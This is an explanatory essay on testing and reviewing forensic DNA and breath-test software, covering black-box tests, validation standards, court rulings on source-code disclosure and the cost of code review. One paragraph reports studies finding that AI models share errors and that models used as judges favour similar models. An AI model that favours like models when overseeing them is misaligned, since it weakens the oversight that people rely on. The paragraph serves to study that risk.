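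Elementary arithmetic can expose some bad inputs. Meester gives the example of an analyst who says that an event A has a probability of 0.2, but 0.8 if B happened and 0.5 if it did not. No probability for B makes this possible, since the overall figure has to lie between 0.5 and 0.8. He found an inconsistency in a real case he worked on, and he thinks such errors can enter subtly when the figures come from different sources. He accepts that a complete Bayesian network prevents this error, because its tables always define a consistent model.

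Limits on computation can also introduce errors into the model. In the Simonshaven network, the defendant and the man in the bushes each had a separate yes/no variable, although exactly one of them was supposed to be the killer. A single variable with two values would have been cleaner, but the authors told Meester that the tables would then have been too large to run. They used a workaround that they knew was incorrect but considered the error insignificant. Meester could not check whether it was. A correct hand calculation from their tables would have reproduced the error.

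The usual defence of subjective numbers is that they can still reflect a careful assessment of the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people can use a range instead of an exact figure. That answers part of the objection. In *Adams*, giving a range of 36% to 98% would have been more honest than giving a single figure of 85%, but it would have been little help to a jury that had to decide.

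Meester accepts explicit Bayesian calculation where the numbers have a basis, for example on whether DNA came from a particular person. In his own casework he uses the theorem mainly to keep the reasoning sound. Limiting calculation in this way seems right, because the other side can examine the database used to estimate a DNA profile's frequency, whereas the probability that a guilty man's former girlfriend would give him an alibi has no identifiable source.

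The jury network has inputs of the second kind, and writing out the eight products shows how much they matter. Fenton and Neil assumed that juries go wrong 1% of the time, by convicting without hard evidence or acquitting in spite of it. If the figure is 10%, the last factor in each product becomes 0.1 or 0.9, and the probability that an acquitted person is guilty rises from 7% to 46%. An old conviction still lowers that probability, to 34%. Fenton and Neil's claim about the direction of the effect therefore still holds, but the 7% depends so heavily on the assumed error rate that it is almost worthless.

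## Testing a system without repeating its calculation

One run of a DNA program may take 800,000 steps, which nobody will repeat by hand. Anyone who can operate the program can still test it with a black-box test, in which the tester chooses the inputs and examines the outputs without needing the source code. The main kinds, in order of increasing effort, are running cases with known answers, checking properties that must hold, checking calibration on simulated cases, and comparing results with those of an independent program.

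Much of the evidence about such tests concerns probabilistic genotyping software. A laboratory measures the DNA in a sample, such as a swab from a door handle that several people touched. An analyst enters the measurements, the suspect's DNA profile and an estimate of how many people contributed. The program then prints a likelihood ratio comparing two hypotheses, for example that the suspect and two unknown people left the DNA, and that three unknown people did.

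### Cases with known answers

The simplest test is to run the program on cases whose right answers we already know. Anyone can use the three probabilities worked out by hand for the jury network (0.0741, 0.0503 and 0.8788) to test any other Bayesian network program in a few minutes. A wrong answer shows that something is wrong, but a faulty program can still give the right answer in some cases. The bloodstain program that dropped everything after the first decimal place would pass a test with a blood type frequency of 0.1 and fail one with 0.14.

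Laboratories test DNA programs on mixtures of samples from known people. *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems* (Riman, Iyer and Vallone, 2021) used 428 such mixtures of two to four people, taken from a public dataset, to test STRmix, a commercial program, and EuroForMix, an open-source one. Each program made 1,257 comparisons with contributors and 1,257 with non-contributors. Both programs separated the two groups well when there was plenty of good DNA from few people. As the DNA became scarcer or more damaged, or the number of contributors rose, the likelihood ratios for both groups moved towards 1, which favours neither hypothesis. In two comparisons, STRmix gave a real contributor to a two-person mixture a ratio of 0, which would have ruled that person out.

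Riman and colleagues gave both programs the true number of contributors, which analysts can only estimate in a real case, and a wrong estimate can greatly change the result. In *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software*, a study of another program, treating a three-person mixture as a four-person one cut one contributor's average ratio by a factor of about a million. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, written by developers of such programs, describes an exercise in which many users analysed the same sample with STRmix. Of 173 responses, nine wrongly excluded a real contributor because the user had assumed one person too few. The other ratios ranged from about 20,000 to 4 million, mostly because of settings in the software that reads the raw measurements. A test that supplies the true number is therefore weak evidence of the results analysts will produce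 with the program.

### How many cases are enough

A program that errs in 1% of cases has a probability of 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, of getting 299 cases in a row right. A tester who checks 299 cases and finds no errors can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. If errors occur, the tester needs more tests to make the same claim.

| Error rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Tests needed with no errors | Tests needed with one error |
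|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The number of tests is easy to overstate when many of them share an input. *Development and validation of open-source software for DNA mixture interpretation* compared 18 mixtures with 100 simulated people who had not contributed to them, and no likelihood ratio reached 1. If all 1,800 comparisons count as separate tests, the rate of false inclusions is below about 0.17%. But a program often goes wrong because of something in the mixture, such as very little DNA, and then all 100 comparisons with that mixture may go wrong together. Counting each mixture as one test leaves only 18 tests, which can show only that the rate is below about 15%.

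These figures also hold only if the test cases resemble the real ones, ideally because they were drawn at random from the same population. A perfect score on 2,995 clean two-person mixtures puts no upper limit on the error rate for damaged five-person mixtures or for a later version of the program.

### Properties that must hold

A tester who doesn't know the right answer may still know how two answers should be related. Entering the variables of the jury network in a different order should not change the probability of 0.0741, apart from sampling error if the program uses random numbers. In an accounting system, recording a delivery and then reversing it should leave the balance where it started. That test would have exposed the Horizon bug that turned £13,910 into £27,820. A computer can generate thousands of such tests, but they miss every error that leaves the expected relationship intact,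 such as the shortened blood type frequency, which gives the same wrong ratio whatever the order of the inputs.

People sometimes dispute whether a property should hold. DNA programs combine results from many places in a person's DNA, called loci. The Forensic Institute's *when nothing means something* describes a murder case in which the program likeLTD analysed DNA from a hair. Four loci gave no results in any of three runs, yet for three of those loci the program calculated a ratio above 1, which favours the prosecution. It seems obvious that a locus with no data should give a ratio of exactly 1, but the programmers could reply that a missing signal is itself evidence, because some DNA types are more likely than others to leave none. They may be right, but they would have to show that their model predicts missing signals accurately.

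### Likelihood ratios for people who did not contribute

Likelihood ratios have a property that is especially useful in testing. In the bloodstain case, 1 stranger in 10 has the matching blood type and gets a ratio of 10, while the other nine get 0. The average is 10 ÷ 10 = 1. If the model is right, the average for people who did not contribute is always 1, and a short derivation shows why. Write P(E if contributed) for the probability of a result E when the person contributed, and P(E if not) when they did not. Adding over all possible results gives

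average ratio = sum of P(E if not) × [P(E if contributed) ÷ P(E if not)] = sum of P(E if contributed) = 1.

At most 1 non-contributor in 10,000 should therefore get a ratio of 10,000 or more, because a larger share would push the average above 1 by itself. In general, the share that reaches a ratio of x is at most 1/x. *False donors and Importance sampling*, a set of course slides from the University of Washington, traces the rule to the mathematician Alan Turing and suggests testing a DNA profile against laboratory staff or simulated people.

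Suppose a tester simulates 10,000 people from the population's DNA frequencies and compares each with the same mixture. Two ratios of 10,000 or more would not be evidence of a fault, because even at the permitted rate of one in 10,000, about a quarter of such tests would produce at least two. But if 12 people reached 10,000, the average ratio would be at least 12. The chance of that many at the permitted rate is less than one in a billion, so some of the program's large ratios must be too large, at least for this mixture. The test would not show whether the fault was in the code or in the model of how DNA behaves. If the tester used real people instead, the cause could also be a frequency table for the wrong population, or relatives of a contributor among the people tested.

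*Are low LRs reliable?* found, in real and simulated data, that non-contributors got high likelihood ratios significantly less often than the rule allows. It treats this as strong evidence that low ratios are reliable, which seems too generous because the rule only sets an upper limit. A program that always printed half the correct ratio would pass more easily than a correct one. A useless program that printed 1 for everybody would also pass, and its average would be exactly right.

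A stricter test compares how often each ratio occurs among real contributors and non-contributors. With equal numbers of comparisons for each group, ratios near 100 should occur about 100 times as often among contributors. The program that halves every ratio fails because its results of 50 occur 100 times as often among contributors, instead of 50 times. The program that always prints 1 still passes, so the tester must also check that results differ between the two groups.

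Very large ratios cannot be tested directly, because checking a ratio of x takes at least x comparisons. Testers usually use importance sampling instead, simulating matching people more often than they really occur and counting each one for less. If a tenth of real people have the blood type but half the simulated people do, each simulated person with it counts as 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 of a person. This takes much less work but assumes the frequencies are correct, so it cannot reveal errors in them.

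### Calibration on simulated cases

Simulation-based calibration tests a program on cases generated from its own model. The tester draws a true answer at random according to the model's prior probabilities, simulates evidence from it, gives the program only the evidence, and compares its output with the true answer. In the jury network, if the program gives acquitted people a 0.0741 probability of guilt, about 741 of every 10,000 simulated acquitted people should be guilty. That count typically deviates by about 26, so 730 would be consistent with the program's probability but 900 would not.

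Some programs estimate a quantity, such as the share of a mixture that came from one person, by drawing a set of plausible values. If a correct program draws 99 independent values, the true share is equally likely to be below all of them, above all of them or in any one of the 98 gaps between them, so it should fall outside the set 2% of the time. If it falls outside much more often than that over many simulated cases, the program is too confident. This test would detect a Markov chain that got stuck among the innocent combinations, as a short run on the jury network tends to do.

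The test needs many complete runs, and if one takes an hour, a thousand take six weeks on a single computer. It also cannot detect a fault in the model, because the same model generates the cases and the answers. Fenton and Neil's assumption that juries reach the wrong verdict 1% of the time would pass even if the true figure were 10%. Grouping the cases carelessly can also hide faults. A program that ignored the evidence and gave everybody a 0.0001 probability of guilt would look perfectly calibrated over the whole simulated population, in which 1 person in 10,000 is guilty. It would fail only when the tester looked separately at the people who had been charged.

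### Independent programs and shared failures

The test that takes the most work is to compare the system's output with that of a program someone else wrote. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail on the same case once in a million. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million random cases.

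Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently, and on some cases as many as eight did. Programmers working separately had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. The experiment used students and one small program, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere, but programmers elsewhere probably also make mistakes on the same difficult parts. Programs can also fail together because they share a specification. If it contains a wrong rule, two programs that implement it perfectly will make the same errors.

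DNA programs sometimes disagree even though they share much of their science. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* reports a case from a NIST study in which EuroForMix gave a person likelihood ratios of about 1,000 to 1 million, while STRmix gave about 0. STRmix was right, but the person's profile had been constructed from the DNA types in the mixture, and such a close resemblance would be rare in casework. In *New York v Hillary*, where the right answer is unknown, STRmix gave a ratio of about 100,000 and another program, TrueAllele, apparently gave one slightly below 1.

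One proposal is to call the evidence inconclusive if two programs give likelihood ratios on opposite sides of 1, and otherwise to report the lower ratio. The review objects that a ratio of 1 has no special importance. Suppose the odds that a suspect contributed to the sample are 1 to 1,000 before the DNA evidence. Ratios of 500 and 2,000 are both above 1, but 500 brings the odds to 1 to 2, so he is probably not a contributor, while 2,000 brings them to 2 to 1, so he probably is. The review considers it vital to find out why programs disagree, and a rule for choosing between their answers does not do that.

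Agreement between programs is harder to interpret. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, by TrueAllele's inventor Mark Perlin, concerns *US v. Anderson*, in which police found a gun at the defendant's home in Pennsylvania. The crime laboratory could not interpret the four-person DNA mixture on the gun, but TrueAllele gave a ratio of 11.5 trillion. Perlin's company ran five other programs on the same data, and all of them linked Anderson to the gun. Their ratios ranged from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion, a ten-billion-fold difference, which Perlin attributes to some programs being more powerful. The agreement makes it less likely that a coding error in TrueAllele explains the link. It would not reveal a contaminated swab, because all six programs used the same laboratory data.

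Shared errors also limit how well one AI model can check another. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. (Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.) Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved, and that models used as judges favoured models similar to themselves. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the exact figures may have changed. Comparing two models can still reveal errors, because when they disagree at least one must be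 wrong. But when two strong models agree, that is weaker evidence that the answer is right than it would be if their errors were independent.

### Five validation reports and one standard

Before a US crime laboratory uses a DNA program in casework, it must validate the program internally by testing it on the laboratory's own samples and establishing the range in which it performs acceptably. ASB 018, a standard published in 2020 by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' standards board, sets out requirements for this validation. In *US v. Ortiz* and *US v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded results because the samples were outside the range that the laboratory had validated. The trial judge in *Anderson* counted compliance with ASB 018 in favour of admitting TrueAllele's result.

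Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, compared the standard with five validation reports on versions of STRmix, two from New York City and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland. They listed every requirement containing the word "shall", read the ambiguous ones as permissively as they could, and searched each report for passages that might satisfy them. All five reports could be read as compliant, although three were older than the standard and only Maryland's included a claim of compliance.

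The method has limits. Under the permissive reading, a test of two samples could count as "sufficient studies", and an accreditation body might well be stricter. The researchers could find only these five reports in a public repository, while STRmix's makers say that 91 US laboratories use the software. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software. But the reports have shortcomings however strictly one reads the standard, and Jin and colleagues found them at all five stages of an audit.

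The standard's aims cover the analyst as well as the program, but it defines the system as only software and hardware. Palm Beach and Maryland tested with the true number of contributors. When New York used its analysts' estimates, they were too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and several real contributors got ratios that suggested they had not contributed. The Colorado report shows that ESR, the New Zealand institute behind STRmix, supplied the summary and data files, so the laboratory's own analysts may not have made the estimates in the report. Only Colorado and Maryland made mixtures specifically to test relatives, who share more DNA and are more likely to produce false matches.

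The next stage is setting expectations, and the laboratories should have decided in advance what performance was acceptable. The reports mostly used words such as "high" and "close" instead of figures. In Maryland's tests the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%, and the laboratory concluded that the program had performed "as expected". A defence lawyer might have set a different standard, but none of the reports discussed what the people who rely on the results would find acceptable.

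The performance tests were often narrow. All five reports checked accuracy only on samples from a single person, the easiest kind, although the standard also allows simple two-person mixtures. One New York report's study of damaged DNA used a single, deliberately degraded one-person sample and examined only the true contributor's ratio, so it could not reveal false matches. Maryland used 17 five-person mixtures to measure how well the program distinguished contributors from non-contributors, and New York's later report used 40. If each mixture counts as one result, even perfect scores would show only that the error rate was below about 16% in Maryland's test and 7% in New York's. No report discussed whether its samples were sufficient.

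The reports rarely called an error a failure. One New York report described its false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". The other New York report stated that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain wrong results, but nobody had tested whether analysts do. Colorado advised caution. None of the five reports used the errors to rule out particular kinds of sample, which is the main purpose of the testing. Some laboratories decided to report any ratio within a set range, such as 0.001 to 1,000, as inconclusive. That removes weak false matches but not the extreme ones that relatives can produce.

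Finally, the reports gave too little detail for an outsider to check them. They described their samples as "varying" in the amount of DNA without always giving the range, and one showed false positives as dots on a graph without stating their values.

Jin and colleagues blame wording such as "address" and "consider", which a laboratory can satisfy with almost any test. They recommend that standards specify who does what, the minimum work required, and intermediate steps such as writing down the intended range of samples. They also want defence lawyers involved in drafting. *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2023), in which Cybergenetics claims compliance for its TrueAllele system, supports the complaint about wording. The company's answers to five consecutive requirements all begin "These studies have been conducted" and then refer to an appendix.

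Cybergenetics argues that the same document's requirements for crime laboratories do not apply to it, because it is an independent consultant. In *Anderson*, the appeal court accepted that they did not apply to the state laboratory either, because that laboratory did not use TrueAllele. If both are right, the document has a larger gap, because a police force that sends its data to the vendor can avoid the requirement that a laboratory other than the developer validate the program.

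### Letting the defence choose the tests

Even a good validation study gives only an average over the cases its designers chose. Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, imagine a program that is right on 99% of DNA mixtures and always wrong on the other 1%. A defendant whose mixture is in the 1% would get a wrong result despite the high average. They propose a three-step process in which the defence chooses the tests.

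The defence first collects the available cases with known answers, for example from public datasets and past validation studies. Next it picks groups of cases that share features with the defendant's. If his mixture has two contributors and 150 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA, one group might contain two-person mixtures with 100 to 200 picograms. Another might contain two-person mixtures that went through the same make of laboratory equipment. Finally, the defence chooses a measure of performance and a threshold, such as a false inclusion rate below 1%. The program passes only if it meets the threshold in every group, and it fails if any group has too few cases for a confident estimate.

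That last rule is hard to meet. Riman and colleagues took 154 two-person mixtures from a public dataset. At one result per mixture, that is about half the 299 needed to show an error rate below 1%, and narrowing them down by the amount of DNA would leave fewer. Many programs would fail for lack of data rather than because of a known error. Abebe and colleagues accept this, on the grounds that missing data may itself show that nobody has tested the program properly for such a case. They also acknowledge that using too many groups, or groups that are too specific, would rule out all statistical software.

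A sound program can also fail a test by chance. If the defence tests 20 independent groups and the program has a 5% chance of failing each one, it will fail at least one 64% of the time. The defence could also pick cases on which the program is known to fail. The rule that evidence must be relevant gives some protection against this, but the proposal leaves open what happens when the prosecution contests the choice. The proposal would probably work best if the defence had to name its groups before seeing any results, and a court then settled disputes about relevance.

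Defendants also need a copy of the program, test data and an expert, but may have none of these. Some vendors refuse research licences even to independent academics, and most public defenders' offices have no technical staff. Abebe and colleagues suggest ready-made testing tools that would let a lawyer enter the features of a case. They also suggest public funding for technologists in defenders' offices, like those at New York's Legal Aid Society.

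### The developers' case for validation studies

Perlin responds in Forensic Magazine that TrueAllele has already been tested. In *Anderson*, the government presented 42 validation studies of the program, eight of them peer-reviewed. One of those eight covered DNA mixtures of up to ten people, which are harder to analyse than the four-person mixture on the gun. On 26 March 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld the decision to admit the evidence. Perlin says Anderson's lawyers had access to the program, a computer to run it on and the validation data, but did no testing.

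This is a strong point, because a test on four-person mixtures similar to the one on the gun would have dealt directly with the worry that general studies don't fit the case, and the defence apparently had what it needed to run one. The studies' peer review is less persuasive. Perlin co-wrote seven of the eight, and Abebe and colleagues note that the eighth acknowledges guidance from him and two of his employees. The court thought this mattered little because anonymous scientists had reviewed the papers. But reviewers don't normally rerun a paper's tests, and they don't choose the samples.

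The court also relied on an error rate of 1 in 146 trillion, the reported chance that an unrelated person would match the gun as strongly as Anderson did. Nobody can have observed such a rate, because confirming it with 95% confidence would take about 437 trillion comparisons without an error. The figure comes from the model, so it leaves out anything the model does not cover, such as a technician swapping two tubes. Swaps are rare, but they are certainly more common than 1 in 146 trillion. The defence argued that the error rate ignored operator mistakes and faults in the code, but the court dismissed this as speculation. Anderson's lawyers had asked for the source code instead of running tests, and the judges refused to authorise what they called a "fishing expedition" through it.

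## Reading the source code

Anderson's lawyers had asked for TrueAllele's source code, the text that programmers write and a computer turns into a running program. Someone who reads the source code can see what the program would do with cases nobody has tried and whether it follows its makers' published method, while someone who can only run the program sees what it does with the cases they try.

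Suppose the bloodstain program contains an extra instruction to use 0.01 when the frequency table has no entry for a blood type. The program then prints a likelihood ratio of 100 for a type whose frequency nobody knows. If such types turn up in 1 case in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that 299 random tests will all miss the instruction. Someone reading the source code could spot it in a minute, and would also see that it isn't in the specification.

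Someone reading source code can miss errors that a simple test would expose. A tired reader could easily overlook a single wrong sign, like the one behind Horizon's reversal bug.

### What a reviewer needs

The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) concerned a man accused of a fatal shooting in Jersey City. The program TrueAllele had linked his DNA to a revolver and a ski mask. The court held that the defence should get the program's source code and documents on its requirements, design, testing, bug reports and changes. A reviewer also needs a record of how the developer built the program, and a copy that runs.

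| Material | What the reviewer does with it |
|---|---|
| Specification, including published formulas | Lists the rules that the code should follow |
| Source code | Looks for each rule, and for steps that no rule mentions |
| Build record (version, settings, code borrowed from others) | Confirms that this code produced the program the laboratory ran |
| Change log | Finds what the developer altered after the validation studies |
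| List of known faults | Checks whether any of them could affect this case |
| Working copy | Triggers suspicious steps and measures their effect |

The reviewer normally starts by building the program and rerunning the defendant's case. If the result differs from the laboratory's by more than sampling error, either the laboratory used different code or the record of its settings is incomplete. Next, the reviewer goes through the case one step at a time and compares the intermediate results with a separate calculation from the published formulas. If the code includes a step that the specification doesn't mention, the reviewer invents a case that triggers it and measures how much the result changes.

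Cybergenetics first offered Pickett's expert, the systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, terms that ruled out most of this. He could look at the code on an isolated computer, at a time and place the company chose, while a company representative watched and a camera recorded him. He could not run the code. He could take notes only by hand and had to surrender them afterwards. Any breach would make him automatically liable for $1 million. The company later let him keep his notes but still required pen and paper and kept the broad liability. Adams objected that he could not inspect the code rigorously without running it, or consult a biologist or statistician without email. He doubted that any expert would accept the liability.

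The defence had drafted its own protective order, a court order limiting who may see the material and what they may do with it. The code would stay on a separate computer supplied by Cybergenetics, nobody with an interest in competing software could see it, and anyone who leaked it would face civil and criminal penalties. But the expert could use software tools and copy relevant lines into a sealed report. This would have protected the secret nearly as well and let the expert do the work. According to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny*, the defence teams in *Pickett* and in a federal case, *United States v. Ellis*, eventually won an electronic copy that they could run.

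### New York's undocumented function

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner wrote its own DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in more than a thousand cases, starting in 2010. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the office to disclose the code, and Adams became the first defence expert to read it. Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* reports that Adams found a function that discards data in certain circumstances. The function contradicted the method the office had described in testimony, at conferences and in peer-reviewed papers.

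The function removed a locus from the calculation when the DNA variants found there together made up about 97% of those in the population. Suppose a sample has three loci with likelihood ratios of 20, 10 and 0.1. The program multiplies them and gets 20. Without the third locus, which favours the defendant, it gets 200. Removing a locus that favours the prosecution would lower the result, so the function could help either side.

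Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist who later advised the court in *Pickett*, ran the code with her colleagues on the 439 samples from the laboratory's validation study. Of these, 104 triggered the function, which shifted results towards false inclusion for people who had not contributed DNA.

The medical examiner's office defended FST as reliable. It later replaced the program with STRmix. Critics took this as an admission that FST was unreliable, while the office described it as a move to newer technology. A judge unsealed FST's source code in late 2017, and the news organisation ProPublica published it online.

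Someone could probably have found this function without reading the code. If about a quarter of samples trigger it, ten samples have a 93% chance of including at least one that does. Anyone who ran FST on ten samples and recalculated the results from the published formulas would probably have seen a mismatch, though not the reason for it. Defence experts could not do this because they had no copy of FST to run.

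### Fourteen faults in STRmix

The New Jersey Appellate Division also cited STRmix, and wrote that analysts discovered coding errors after a court forced the program's makers to reveal the code. The makers deny this. In their reply to the judgment, STRmix (2021), they list 14 coding faults in released versions and attribute none of them to code review. Three were found when users or the developers noticed odd results, and the other 11 were found by calculating the program's intermediate results separately and comparing them. Outsiders had inspected the code three times and missed faults each time. Prosecutors asked the New Jersey court to reconsider because its opinion "relied on incorrect information", according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021).

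The best-known fault affected cases in Queensland, Australia. Briefs in *Pickett* stated, based on a newspaper article, that the fault had produced wrong results in 60 criminal cases and that 24 of them needed new likelihood ratios. According to STRmix, laboratory analysts found the fault in ordinary use, only some of the 60 results were wrong, and the laboratory amended all 24 statements before the cases reached court. Some of the amended ratios were identical to the old ones, partly because Australian laboratories report everything above 100 billion as 100 billion. A check of more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand found the fault in 22, or about 1 in 900.

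Other faults also occurred only under particular conditions. According to a notice from STRmix, versions of the program up to 1.08 counted the suspect's DNA types twice if the prosecution's hypothesis included an unknown person and the user had switched on an allowance for shared ancestry. STRmix's *Summary of miscodes* describes another fault that arose only when several DNA types were missing at the same locus, and calls its effect very minor and in a conservative direction.

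Whether a change to the program counts as "minor" depends on who is judging it. When the developers changed part of the calculation in 2017, the largest shift in their own test was from a ratio of 114, which supports the prosecution, to one of 0.2, which supports the defence, according to STRmix. They described all the shifts as small, which is fair for a program whose results run into the trillions. In a comparison of two other versions, STRmix (2020) found little difference for true contributors and more variation for non-contributors, the people whom a false match would hurt. Much of that variation may be harmless, because a ratio that changes from a millionth to a billionth still points away from the suspect.

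This history is good evidence that separate calculation finds more coding errors than reading does, at least when developers do it, but weaker evidence that reading is useless. Adams testified in a Washington State case that reading the code had taught him important things about how STRmix functions that he could not have learned any other way, but a protective order stopped him from saying what they were. To check the software by separate calculation, a defence expert still needs a working copy that shows the intermediate results.

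### The third breath

In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered Draeger to disclose the code of its Alcotest 7110 breath-testing machine for independent review. The review found a fault that most tests would not trigger. The machine normally takes two breath samples, and takes a third only if the readings differ too much. A third sample produced more data than the program had room to store, and the machine could then report the wrong final figure.

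Draeger accepted the fault existed, but the firm that reviewed the code on its behalf still judged the program reliable. The court largely agreed. It let the state keep using the machine, ordered a correction, and provided a worksheet for recalculating the affected results from the individual readings on the printout.

Matthews and another computer scientist, Mats Heimdahl, also told the New Jersey court that judges in Massachusetts and New Jersey had thrown out more than 30,000 breath tests in a year. These tests are a poor argument for reading code. In New Jersey the question was whether a police sergeant had checked temperatures properly when he calibrated the machines, which concerns how they were operated.

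### Who gets to read the code

In *People v. Chubbs*, a California murder case, the trial court granted access to TrueAllele's code, but an appeal court reversed the order in January 2015. *Declaration of Mark W. Perlin*, prepared for court in 2022, quotes the appeal court's reasoning. The court found that Chubbs had received extensive information about the program's method and assumptions but had not shown why he needed the code to test its results, and so had not made even an initial case for a "particularized need".

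Pickett met the same test. The New Jersey Appellate Division told judges to consider whether the request had a rational basis, including any expert support; how specific it was; how the court could protect the company's secrets; and anything else particular to the case. Adams had supplied a detailed statement on how programs fail and what a review involves. According to Criminal Legal News' *Probabilistic Genotyping on Trial*, the court appears to be the first US appeal court to order disclosure of such code to a defendant.

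The two courts disagreed mainly about what validation studies prove. If good results on known samples show that a program is reliable, a defendant who has the studies needs nothing more. The New Jersey judges thought that someone independent also had to check that the code carried out the published method, which they said nobody had done for TrueAllele. One of the briefs added that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the state had cited. The New Jersey approach seems better on this point, because a defendant who has to name the fault before seeing the code will almost never succeed. A court can still reasonably ask him which question about the program he wants to answer.

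Most courts have sided with the company. Perlin lists 21 decisions refusing access, 14 of them after hearings with expert witnesses. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Source Code* adds a Georgia refusal on 12 February 2026, but it also records that a Virginia court compelled disclosure in a case where nobody had filed a motion to stop it. The number of refusals is weaker evidence than it appears, because later courts often relied on earlier decisions.

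The most important recent refusal is *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026). The court reasons that source code only puts an algorithm into a programming language, and that the defence already had the algorithm. It adds that the defence had a log of changes and bug fixes, and could have compared it with the public code of the other DNA programs. The first argument assumes that the code implements the algorithm correctly, which is what the defence wanted to check. The second fails because another program's code can't reveal a mistake that exists only in TrueAllele.

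The change log is more useful, though it can list only known faults. For example, it can show that Cybergenetics changed its likelihood ratio calculation in February 2014 because the old one could understate a match by a factor of about ten. A lawyer with an older result could then ask for a new calculation.

The two courts also disagreed about whose opinion counts. New Jersey's test is whether a method is generally accepted in its field, and the New Jersey Appellate Division included computer science among the relevant fields. Bove considered only forensic identification, which leaves out the specialists most likely to ask for the code. He did so partly because so much science now uses software that he could see no limit to the wider approach.

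Bove had a better point about the evidence. Experts had read TrueAllele's code under a protective order in *Ellis*, and one of them testified for Anderson without identifying any specific fault. Anderson's lawyers had not asked the *Ellis* court to relax its order so that he could be specific. Still, the episode shows that when experts review code in secret, the next defendant has to start again unless a judge releases what they learned.

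In another New Jersey murder case, *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro*, defence experts saw some of STRmix's code in a limited review. After a hearing, Lemieux (2025) still refused to exclude the results.

### Trade secrets on both sides of the Atlantic

Cybergenetics has spent millions of dollars over two decades on TrueAllele, its flagship product, and Perlin argues that anyone with the source code could copy it. He points to civil cases in which protective orders failed to prevent leaks. He says that repaying the company's legal fees after a leak does not restore the secret's commercial value.

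In *Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology*, Siems, Strandburg and Vincent (2022) doubt that the usual reasons for protecting trade secrets apply to forensic software. One reason is to punish industrial espionage, but disclosing code under a court order doesn't involve espionage. Another is to stop rivals from profiting from somebody else's investment. A rival who copied a DNA program would still have trouble selling it, because crime laboratories want software that courts have already admitted, and each favourable ruling makes the next one easier to get. Laboratories are also rewarded mainly for solving crimes and gain only indirectly from avoiding wrongful convictions, so the market probably won't demand scrutiny if courts don't.

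The makers of STRmix offer its code to defence teams that sign a confidentiality agreement, and it remains one of the most widely used programs. This suggests that a company can survive controlled disclosure, although one that depends on a single product has more to lose from a leak.

European Union law gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, which is different from a right to see the code. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check. The General Data Protection Regulation entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

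The court held that the credit company had to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a rule.

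An explanation of this kind helps someone find a wrong input, such as a missing payment record, or challenge an unsuitable method. It might not reveal a coding fault, because a company that doesn't know about the fault will honestly describe what the program was supposed to do.

### Eight and a half years of reading

The practical objection to code review is the time it takes. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and Perlin estimates that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. His arithmetic is correct, since the reading would take 17,000 hours, or 8.5 working years of 2,000 hours each. But the result depends on the reading speed, which he justifies by describing the code as "dense mathematical text". At 100 lines an hour, one reader would need about ten months.

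Perlin's estimate also creates a problem for him. In Forensic Magazine he notes that defence experts had already inspected the code for a week in another case. At ten lines an hour, a 40-hour week covers 400 lines, or about 0.2% of the program. Either the experts read only that much, and their failure to report a fault in *Anderson* means very little, or they read much faster, and a full review would take far less than eight and a half years.

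A review for one trial doesn't need to cover every line. Software tools can record which lines a computer executes when it processes the defendant's case, and a line that never ran cannot have put a wrong number into the result. If 17,000 lines ran, reviewing them would take 1,700 hours at ten lines an hour, or 170 hours, about a month of work, at 100 lines an hour. The reviewer could shorten this further by starting with the lines that implement the published formulas, those that changed after the last validation study, and those that discard or replace data, which would have included FST's function.

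A complete review makes more sense if its results can be used in many cases. If a reviewer costs $200,000 a year, even a review that took Perlin's eight and a half years would cost $1.7 million. Cybergenetics has used TrueAllele in more than 1,000 criminal cases, so that is less than $1,700 a case. For the next version, reviewers would need to read only the changed lines and the code that depends on them. But somebody would have to pay for the review in advance, and a defendant's lawyer has neither the money nor the time.

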